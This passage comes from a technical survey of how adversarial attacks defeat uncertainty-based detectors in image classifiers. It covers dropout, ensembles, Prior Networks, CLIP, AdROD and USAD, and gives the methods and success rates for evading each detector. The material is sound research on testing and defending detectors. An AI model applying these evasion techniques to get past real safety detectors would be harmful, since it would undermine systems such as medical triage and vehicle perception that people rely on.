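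Their version of the dropout detector runs an image through the network 30 times and adds up the variances of the class probabilities, which gives the epistemic part of the variance split. The detector flags any image that scores above 0.02, the score for two runs that predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6).

On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of the images from two simple attacks, FGSM and JSMA, while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of genuine digits. It caught 75% of those from the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack. When Carlini and Wagner first made low variance one of the attack's aims, the detector still caught 60%, which could have suggested that it was fairly robust. They then searched for images that many dropout versions of the network would all assign to the same wrong class, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time.

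The algebra of the variance split helps to explain why agreement was the better aim. The squares of a member's class probabilities never add up to more than 1, so

Σₖ Varₖ ≤ 1 − Σₖ p̄ₖ².

If the mean prediction gives any class a probability of at least 0.99, the score is at most 0.0199 and the detector accepts the image. An attacker can therefore evade this detector by making the mean prediction confident enough, without considering the variance.

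On CIFAR-10, the detector did better against the unaware attacker and caught 95% of the Carlini–Wagner attack images. Evading it required changes about five times as large as those needed to fool the network alone, but still too small for a person to see. On MNIST, evading the detector raised the average size of the change (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what people notice.

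Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten detectors that was "not completely broken". The attacker can't know which units dropout will switch off, so the image has to fool versions of the network the attacker has never seen. That is nearly as hard as fooling a network without access to it. But the resulting images transfer well to other networks. On MNIST, images made against one network fooled another, trained on different data, 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the changes were 15% larger.

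On MNIST, evading the density score of Feinman and colleagues took a slightly larger change than evading dropout, 3.81, although Carlini and Wagner describe the dropout figure as the largest. On CIFAR-10, the density score failed even against an attacker who was unaware of it, because 80% of the attacked photographs had a higher density than their originals.

### Would a better posterior help?

Dropout samples stay close to one trained network, so the detector's failure might reflect a poor approximation of the posterior. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, attacked Gaussian process classifiers, whose uncertainty is much smoother than that of a dropout network. Each task had two classes, such as ones and nines or spam and ordinary email, and the models learned from only 750 examples. The attacker looked for the smallest change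 that would give the wrong class a probability above 0.95 without raising the uncertainty above that of the original input.

The attack succeeded on every input, although the probability often stopped just short of its target, at about 0.948. Keeping uncertainty low required almost no extra change to the digits. For threes against eights, the average change per input value was 0.030, compared with 0.029 for an attack that targeted only confidence. The changes were larger for some clothing pictures.

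The same inputs also fooled Bayesian neural networks that the attack had not targeted, often with low variance between the sampled predictions. When inputs made by attacking an ordinary network fooled the Bayesian networks, the variance was generally high. Variance can therefore be used to detect an attack made without regard to uncertainty, but this can miss an attack that kept uncertainty low on a different model.

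Feng and colleagues tested HMC, dropout and two kinds of variational inference against an attacker with full access to the network and its posterior. In their combined attack, the attacker first tries to cause a wrong label and then to lower the total uncertainty, within the same budget as before. Lowering the uncertainty doesn't require the true label. The table gives average selective accuracy, in percent. As before, about 85 is perfect, 50 is chance and about 15 is total failure. The final column is for unfamiliar images that the attacker altered only to lower their uncertainty.

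| Data | Method | Attack on label | Attack on label and uncertainty | Unfamiliar images, attack on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 63.2 | 60.2 | 47.2 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 20.0 |
| MNIST | Variational, weights | 35.3 | 20.3 | 18.0 |
| MNIST | Variational, functions | 38.8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | HMC | 47.7 | 41.3 | 45.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Dropout | 31.9 | 28.9 | 21.4 |
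| Fashion-MNIST | Variational, weights | 30.7 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Variational, functions | 30.9 | 24.2 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 22.9 | 19.7 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational, weights | 19.8 | 19.9 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational, functions | 20.8 | 20.1 | 15.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the scores of all three methods fell to about 20 under the combined attack, so the detectors mostly rejected clean photographs and accepted attacked ones. Targeting the uncertainty made little difference there, because the attack on the label had already made the networks confident. It had a much larger effect on variational inference on MNIST, where one score fell from 38.8 to 17.5.

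HMC on MNIST was again an exception to Feng and colleagues' conclusion that all the methods fail. It scored 60.2 under the combined attack, which is above chance, while the other methods all scored below 30. Its uncertainty therefore still carried some information about the attack, even after the attacker had tried to remove that information. But 60.2 is less than a third of the way from chance to perfect, and on Fashion-MNIST HMC fell further below chance.

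HMC had the highest score in every column that includes it, but the evidence comes from a small network and only 100 posterior samples, and a stronger attack might remove the remaining advantage. The set-up is also unclear, because an appendix describes HMC training on 10,000 digits with about 96% accuracy, while the results list 99.26%. HMC required too much computation to run on CIFAR-10.

The attack on unfamiliar images was even more effective. It lowered the detectors' scores from between 75 and 84 to between 15 and 21, except for HMC, which fell to just below chance. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar images were house numbers, and scores of about 15 mean that the altered house numbers usually looked less uncertain than genuine CIFAR-10 photographs. A system that rejected uncertain inputs would therefore have tended to reject the photographs and accept the house numbers.

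These attacks, like the detectors, used only total uncertainty. Pushing total uncertainty towards zero also forces mutual information towards zero, but it doesn't force the expected pairwise KL divergence (EPKL) down in the same way.

### Changing the confidence but not the answer

Some attackers may want to corrupt the uncertainty estimate without changing the predicted label. The attack in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) does this by making networks less confident when they are right and more confident when they are wrong. Accuracy stays the same, so monitoring it would not reveal the attack. The changes to the image can be very small because it never has to cross a decision boundary.

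The damage was measured by the average error rate among accepted predictions, from the most confident few to all of them. For an ensemble of five networks on ImageNet, the attack raised this from 6.4% to 38.1%, while accuracy stayed at 77.61%. Accepting predictions in random order would give 22.4%, so ranking them by the ensemble's confidence had become worse than ranking them at random. The attacker could see only the ensemble's predicted labels and used other networks of the same design to build the attack. Changes to the images were limited to 5% of the pixel range and averaged about 2.3%. With a limit of 0.5%, the average error rate was still 27.9%.

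Dropout did not prevent this. With 30 passes of a smaller network and the entropy of the mean prediction as the score, the average error rate rose from 9.5% to 27.5%, about what random order would give. Ensembles held up better than a single network, and larger ensembles better than smaller ones. The attacker's main obstacle is needing the true labels, or a good guess at them, to know which predictions to make more confident.

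An attacker who wants to raise uncertainty everywhere doesn't need the labels. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, give the example of a hospital that uses a network's uncertainty to decide whether a patient needs more tests. Raising it for every patient would overload the hospital with unnecessary work. An attacker could also cause so many false alarms in a detector that its operators raise the threshold or switch it off.

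### Attacks on disagreement itself

Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on EPKL, or on the mutual information of an ensemble of separately trained networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) examines mutual information, among other measures, under attack, but for single networks that output a distribution over predictions. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) tests an attack on an ensemble's labels and agreement together, but that ensemble had been trained to disagree on attacked images.

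The closest test for ordinary ensembles uses variance to measure uncertainty. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) attacked dropout networks and ensembles of five separately trained networks on CIFAR-10. The attack aimed to lower uncertainty, whether or not the predicted label was right. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the variance between members fell to about 10⁻⁶ for the ensembles and about 10⁻⁴ for dropout networks that had started at a similar level. They concluded that deep ensembles were the least robust of the methods they tested.

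It is surprising that the ensemble was easier to attack than dropout, because separately trained networks disagree more than dropout samples on most unfamiliar inputs. A likely reason is that the attacker knows all five networks in the ensemble, while dropout draws new members at random for every image. Ledda and colleagues suggest that a larger ensemble would be harder to attack. The result doesn't contradict Galil and El-Yaniv's finding, because they compared ensembles with single networks.

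For dropout, attacks that strengthened the class already favoured by the average prediction lowered the variance more than attacks on the variance itself, much as in Carlini and Wagner's test. An attacker who also wants a wrong label has a harder task, because the image must first cross the decision boundary, where uncertainty is high. In another test, with unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images, the attacks eventually made the detectors reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones.

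The variance results don't show what would happen to EPKL. If one member gives the second of two classes a probability of one in a thousand and the other gives it one in a trillion, the summed variance is only 0.0000005, but EPKL is 0.005. In ensemble C from the earlier examples, the summed variance is 100 times as high, but EPKL is 0.0018. An attack could therefore remove nearly all of the variance and leave a noticeable EPKL.

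This doesn't make EPKL safe. An attacker who knows the members could try to lower it by making their smallest probabilities agree. It is an open question whether the attacker can do this within a normal budget while also changing the label.

### Is detection easier than classification?

Many researchers turned to detection because classifying adversarial inputs correctly was so difficult. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two problems are closely linked. Suppose a system accepts a clean image x and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within distance ε of x. That system can, in principle, be turned into a classifier that correctly labels every image within ε/2 of x without rejecting any.

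Let x̂ be an attacked image within ε/2 of x. If the system accepts x̂, its label for x̂ is correct. If the system rejects x̂, we search for any image within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts. At least one exists, because the system accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x̂. Whichever image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the system must label it correctly, and that label is also correct for x̂.

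The converse holds for the usual pixel distances. A classifier that is robust within ε/2 can be made into a detector by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. If an attacked image at distance ε from the original image x got past this rule with a wrong label, the image halfway between them would also have the wrong label. This is impossible, because the halfway image is within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right.

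Tramèr used the result to check published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector's results implied 75% accuracy under attack at a distance of 2.9, and therefore a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, when the best classifier at the time had 30%. The results for 12 of 14 detectors implied classifiers better than any known. One of the 12 was the detector of Feinman and colleagues, which implied an accuracy of at least 43% on CIFAR-10, compared with 36% for the best classifier.

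Tramèr's result is a reason to be suspicious of detectors, but it doesn't prove that any particular one fails. The search in the proof is far too slow for a deep network, so a practical detector could exist even if the corresponding robust classifier is impractical. Tramèr argues that such a detector would still be surprising, because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. The proof also relies on a true distance between images. The usual measure of a patch's size isn't one, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who places a patch on part of an image.

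The check also requires a threshold, so an AUROC alone is not enough. It takes the sum of the false-alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate as an upper bound on the system's error rate under attack. If these are 20%, 19% and 5%, the implied accuracy under attack is at least 56%. Most of the AUROCs reported for mutual information and EPKL therefore can't be compared with results for robust classifiers.

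### What a fair evaluation must contain

In a fair test, the attacker has full knowledge of the system and targets both the label and the score that the detector uses. If the system predicts with the ensemble average, the attack has to target that average. One failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness, since the dropout detector withstood the first adaptive attack but not the second.

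Raising the budget is a useful way to test the attack itself, and Feng and colleagues recommend it. With a large enough budget, an attacker can turn one digit into a genuine example of another, which no detector should be able to flag as adversarial. Tramèr describes an MNIST detector that must have been tested with too weak an attack, because its results implied at least 74% accuracy under attack at a distance of 8.9, much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

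Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of attacks caught when the detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine inputs. Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high in practice. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial and the detector catches 75% of attacks, then out of 100,000 inputs it would catch 75 attacks and raise 999 false alarms. Only about 7% of its alarms would be real.

They also recommend testing on more than MNIST and releasing the code. They had to rebuild seven of their ten detectors because the original code was unavailable, while the errors in the cats-and-dogs test were found because Smith and Gal had published their code. To show that EPKL improves on mutual information or total uncertainty, evaluators would also have to attack each score separately, with the same budget and the same ensemble. An attack aimed only at total uncertainty could make EPKL look robust because nobody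 had tried to lower it.

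## Can detection be improved by training for it or by changing the test?

Most of the networks in the last two sections were trained only to classify genuine images, so their training didn't teach them to be uncertain about attacked ones. Researchers have tried training networks to be uncertain about attacked images, making ensemble members harder to fool all at once, and looking for evidence of an attack other than class probabilities.

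### A network that outputs a distribution over predictions

A Prior Network is a single network that imitates an ensemble. For each input it outputs K positive numbers, α₁ to α_K, which define a Dirichlet distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities. Each draw from this distribution acts as an ensemble member. The mean prediction gives class k a probability of αₖ/α₀, where α₀, the precision, is the sum of the K numbers. The draws lie close to the mean when the precision is high and can differ widely when it is low.

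Malinin and Gales, in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, apply the standard entropy split to this distribution. No sampling is needed, because the average entropy of the draws has an exact formula:

aleatoric = Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) [ψ(α₀ + 1) − ψ(αₖ + 1)].

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Subtracting this expected entropy from the entropy of the mean prediction gives the mutual information. EPKL reduces to (K − 1)/α₀, so it depends only on the number of classes K and the precision α₀. With two classes and α = (1, 1), every bias of a coin is equally likely, and the formulas give 0.193 for mutual information and 0.5 for EPKL, as before.

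Training needs a target distribution for every image, but each image comes with only a label. Malinin and Gales therefore set the target's parameters by hand, using β + 1 for the labelled class and 1 for every other class. β is typically 100 for familiar images. For unfamiliar images it is 0, which makes the target flat.

The original training method minimised the forward divergence, KL(target‖network). This works for clear images but not for ambiguous ones. Suppose people label a smudged digit as a 1 half the time and as a 7 the other half. On average, the loss then trains the network to match a mixture of two targets, one peaked near certainty of a 1 and the other near certainty of a 7. Forward KL heavily penalises the network for giving low density to either peak, so the network covers both by lowering its precision. With two classes and β = 100, the best fit is about α = (0.21, 0.21),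 which has a mutual information of 0.457. That is more than twice the value for complete ignorance, so the smudged digit would look more unfamiliar than the ankle boot.

Malinin and Gales reverse the divergence to KL(network‖target). Averaged over the two labels, this loss equals a constant plus the divergence to a single Dirichlet whose parameters are the average of the two targets, (51, 51). This Dirichlet has one sharp peak at even odds and a mutual information of only 0.005 nats, so nearly all of the 0.693 nats of total uncertainty counts as aleatoric, as it should.

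Their experiments are consistent with this analysis. On artificial data with three overlapping classes, forward training made mutual information higher along the boundaries between classes than outside the data, and reverse training corrected this. The error rate on CIFAR-10 was 14.7% with forward training, 7.5% with reverse training and 8.0% for an ordinary network.

How well a network detected unfamiliar images depended on the examples it saw in training. A Prior Network trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as its unfamiliar examples, detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.982, against 0.895 for an ensemble of five networks. But a Prior Network trained on CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet as its unfamiliar examples, detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.578, against 0.765 for the ensemble.

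### Training on attacked images

To detect attacks, Malinin and Gales replaced the unfamiliar examples with images that they attacked during training, using the single-step FGSM. The target for an attacked image still favours the correct class, but with β = 1. For ten classes, the two targets have these values:

| Target | Probability of correct class | Total | Aleatoric | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
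| Genuine image, (101, 1, …, 1) | 0.918 | 0.463 | 0.428 | 0.035 |
| Attacked image, (2, 1, …, 1) | 0.182 | 2.272 | 1.929 | 0.343 |

A network that learned these targets perfectly would still classify the attacked image correctly, and its mutual information would be ten times as high for that image as for a genuine one.

The attacker in their test knew about the detector, could take up to 1,000 steps, and could change each pixel by up to 30 on the 0–255 scale. The attacker tried to make the second most likely class the predicted one while keeping the overall spread of the mean prediction the same.

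Malinin and Gales measured a joint success rate, the share of attacks that both change the prediction and pass the detector. They set the threshold so that this rate equals the share of genuine images wrongly rejected. A rate of 0.5 means the detector is useless. On CIFAR-10, the rate after 1,000 steps was 0.25 for the Prior Network and 0.5 for an ordinary network, an adversarially trained network (trained on correctly labelled attacked images) and their dropout versions. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100. Attacks built on a separately trained copy of the Prior Network failed completely.

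At a rate of 0.25, a quarter of attacks still succeed while the system rejects a quarter of genuine images. The attack also didn't directly target mutual information, the score the detector used. It controlled only the mean prediction, whereas mutual information also depends on the precision. Malinin and Gales also tried an attack on the whole Dirichlet, but found it harder to optimise and less aggressive. An attack that directly lowered mutual information would be a stricter test. Malinin and Gales present the benefit as forcing the attacker to use more computation, and acknowledge that they tested only attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

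### Restoring uncertainty in CLIP

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) later found the same overconfidence in CLIP, a much larger model. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the candidate classes, so it can handle classes for which it had no labelled training images. The paper tested CLIP on 16 datasets against PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. With a perturbation budget of only 1/255, AutoAttack cut average accuracy from about 64% to 0.5%. On most of the datasets, all three attacks also lowered the entropy of the predictions.

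To correct the drop in uncertainty under attack, Lu and colleagues converted CLIP's similarity scores into the parameters of a Dirichlet and retrained the image encoder. Their loss rewards correct labels on attacked images and adds the reverse divergence, KL(attacked‖clean), between the Dirichlets for the two versions of an image. They report that retraining largely removed the drop. Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 30.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell to 54.2%. With the forward divergence, the figures were 24.4% and 36.7%.

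Lu and colleagues attribute this difference to the tendency of reverse KL to concentrate on one peak, which lets the network keep low evidence for irrelevant classes. The argument for reverse KL in Prior Networks doesn't explain the difference, because it applies when only labels are available. Malinin and Gales say that forward KL is sensible when the full target distribution is known, as it is here.

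Their method is also designed for calibration, which means matching confidence to accuracy, rather than for detection. The added loss pulls the prediction for an attacked image towards the prediction for the clean one. If it succeeded completely, both images would have the same uncertainty, and a detector couldn't use uncertainty to tell them apart. The attacks in their tests aimed to change the predicted label, so the results don't show whether the restored uncertainty would withstand an attack on the uncertainty itself.

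The system in *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) is designed to detect adversarial inputs. It makes ten altered copies of an image, for example by flipping or blurring it, and measures how much the network's predictions and internal features vary across these copies. An evidential classifier, which outputs a Dirichlet distribution much as a Prior Network does, then labels the image as clean or as one of five kinds of attack. AUROC averaged about 0.92 and ranged from 0.961 for FGSM to 0.883 for geometric changes such as rotation.

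These figures are weak evidence of security because none of the reported attacks targeted the detector. The comparison with rival methods lists their features but gives no scores. Boughdiri and colleagues say they trained the evidential classifier only on clean images, so it is unclear how it learned to name five kinds of attack. Its epistemic uncertainty is about the type of attack, not what the image shows.

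### Making members harder to fool together

Training ensemble members to respond differently should make it harder for one perturbation to fool them all in the same way, and the 2019 work on promoting ensemble diversity did make attacks transfer less between members. But low transfer doesn't show that an ensemble can resist an attacker who optimises against every member at once. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) note that many ensemble defences rely on adversarial training or a fixed set of networks, which may limit their robustness to an attacker with full knowledge. Ledda and colleagues showed the danger of a fixed set by attacking five known networks, although those networks weren't trained to differ.

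AdROD therefore keeps changing the members of its ensemble. It protects object detectors in self-driving cars, where an attacker might stick a printed patch on a stop sign to hide it from the car. A hypernetwork (a network that generates another network's weights) turns random noise into new object detectors for each video frame. Generating every weight would take a hypernetwork with 635 million parameters, so AdROD generates only a small correction to an existing detector, which takes about 10 million.

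Training penalises correlation between the weights of different ensemble members. Each member also shuffles the pixels within small blocks of the image in its own way, and is trained on images shuffled the same way. Wu and colleagues tested the two changes against a patch designed to hide stop signs. The patch succeeded in 70.5% of images with neither change, 61.3% with the weight penalty alone, 49.8% with shuffling alone and 19.5% with both.

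AdROD then uses disagreement among its ten members to recover hidden objects. A patch rarely hides a sign from all of them equally, so their scores for whether an object is present vary more at the sign than at most false detections. The system normally discards detections with low confidence, but it keeps the ten with the highest variance in each frame. This rule helps keep its accuracy on ordinary images close to that of the unprotected detector (0.541 against 0.562 on a standard measure). Running all ten members on every frame limited the system to only 5.4 frames a second on a computer of the kind used in vehicles.

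Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who know the design, the generator and the noise distribution, but not the noise drawn for a particular frame. These attackers can generate similar detectors and optimise a patch against them. Their highest success rate was 25.7%, compared with 19.5% for an attacker who knew only the original detector. Wu and colleagues then added a penalty on the variance between the generated detectors, to make the selection rule less likely to keep the hidden sign. The penalty made the attack on AdROD less successful at every strength they tried. They suggest that hiding the sign conflicts with making the detectors agree.

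The attack may have been too weak. When the attacker optimised against ten generated detectors instead of two, success against the original, unprotected detector fell from about 62% to between 22% and 33%. Using more detectors should give the attacker a more accurate estimate of the defence, so the fall suggests the optimisation was working poorly. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on the dropout detector also had limited success before a better attack defeated the detector. AdROD's results are encouraging, but 25.7% is best read as a lower bound on the success rate an informed attacker could achieve.

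### Looking inside the network

Class probabilities discard most of what a network computes about an image. *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) introduces BATER, a detector that uses the hidden layers instead. BATER runs an image through a Bayesian network several times and collects the values of all the units in a layer. It then compares the distribution of these values with the distribution for training images of the predicted class. For example, if an attack makes the network classify a cat as an aeroplane, the final prediction may match that of a real aeroplane while the hidden values do not.

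BATER measures the difference by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. It calculates this distance for several layers, and a simple classifier uses the results to decide whether the input is adversarial. Li, Hsieh and colleagues prove that random weights make the difference between clean and attacked outputs at least as large as fixed weights do, if the weights vary symmetrically and a linear approximation to the network's gradients holds.

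The most useful layers depend on the attack. On CIFAR-10, PGD produced larger differences in the deeper layers, while the Carlini–Wagner attack produced larger differences in layers nearer the input. BATER chooses its layers using examples of attacks, so it could choose badly for an attack it hasn't seen. Li, Hsieh and colleagues report that it outperformed detectors based on the distance to known examples, such as the Mahalanobis distance. They also tested BATER against attacks that used knowledge of how it works, and describe its performance as reasonable. There is reason for caution, because the density score of Feinman and colleagues also relied on a hidden layer and failed once attackers targeted it.

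### Testing a batch instead of one image

A detector can also judge many inputs together. Suppose that attacked images score higher than clean ones by only half a standard deviation on average. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean images, a detector that judges each image separately catches about 13% of attacks. Averaging the scores of a batch cancels much of the random variation between images. If the scores are independent and every image in an attacked batch is attacked, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean batches catches about 47% of attacked batches of ten images and 97% of those of fifty.

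Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test whether a batch comes from the same source as a reference set of clean images. They use two statistics, both calculated from a network's internal features:

- Variance discrepancy is the squared difference between the spread of the features in the batch and their spread in the reference set.
- Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy measures how differently the features of the two sets respond when random noise is added to each image.

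Neither statistic measures aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty as the entropy split defines them. The first can't be computed for a single image, because one image has no spread. Because the difference is squared, the test responds whether an attack increases or decreases the spread of the features, which avoids the problem that entropy rises under some attacks and falls under others.

USAD combines the two statistics and sets its threshold with a permutation test. The test pools the batch with the reference set, repeatedly splits the images at random and recalculates the statistic for each split. It raises an alarm if the real value is higher than 95% of the random ones. If the batch comes from the same source as the reference set, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

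Zhou and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table gives the share of fully attacked batches that each test detected. In each row, the adaptive attack tried to cause wrong labels while keeping that row's statistic low.

| Statistic | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
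| Spread of features | Adaptive | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.416 | 0.614 |
| Response to noise | PGD | 0.486 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| Response to noise | Adaptive | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.768 | 0.914 |
| Both (USAD) | PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Both (USAD) | Adaptive | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The spread of features was the best single statistic against ordinary PGD but the worst against an attacker who knew about it. The combination did much better against the informed attacker, which suggests that hiding both signs of an attack at once is harder than hiding either one. These results are among the best for any detector against an informed attacker. They don't conflict with Tramèr's proof that detection is nearly as hard as classification, because that proof applies to detectors that make a decision on each image.

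An attacker can make the test less effective by mixing attacked images with clean ones. In the simple example above, if a fifth of the images are attacked, the average difference is a fifth as large, so the batch must be about 25 times as big for the same detection rate. Zhou and colleagues tested this with batches of 50 images and ordinary PGD attacks. USAD detected 90% of the batches when 40% of the images were attacked, but only 35% when 20% were. The spread of features alone detected 78% of the batches with 20% attacked, but it is easier to evade. Their main results don't include an attacker who both mixes in clean images and targets the test.

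The false-alarm guarantee applies to only one batch, so someone who tests 20 clean batches at the 5% level has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It also doesn't cover harmless changes, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge can trigger the test if they alter the same features. The test doesn't identify which images in the batch are attacked, so Zhou and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm by starting other defences or sending the inputs to a person. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer, such as a missed stop sign, could get it before the batch was large enough to test.
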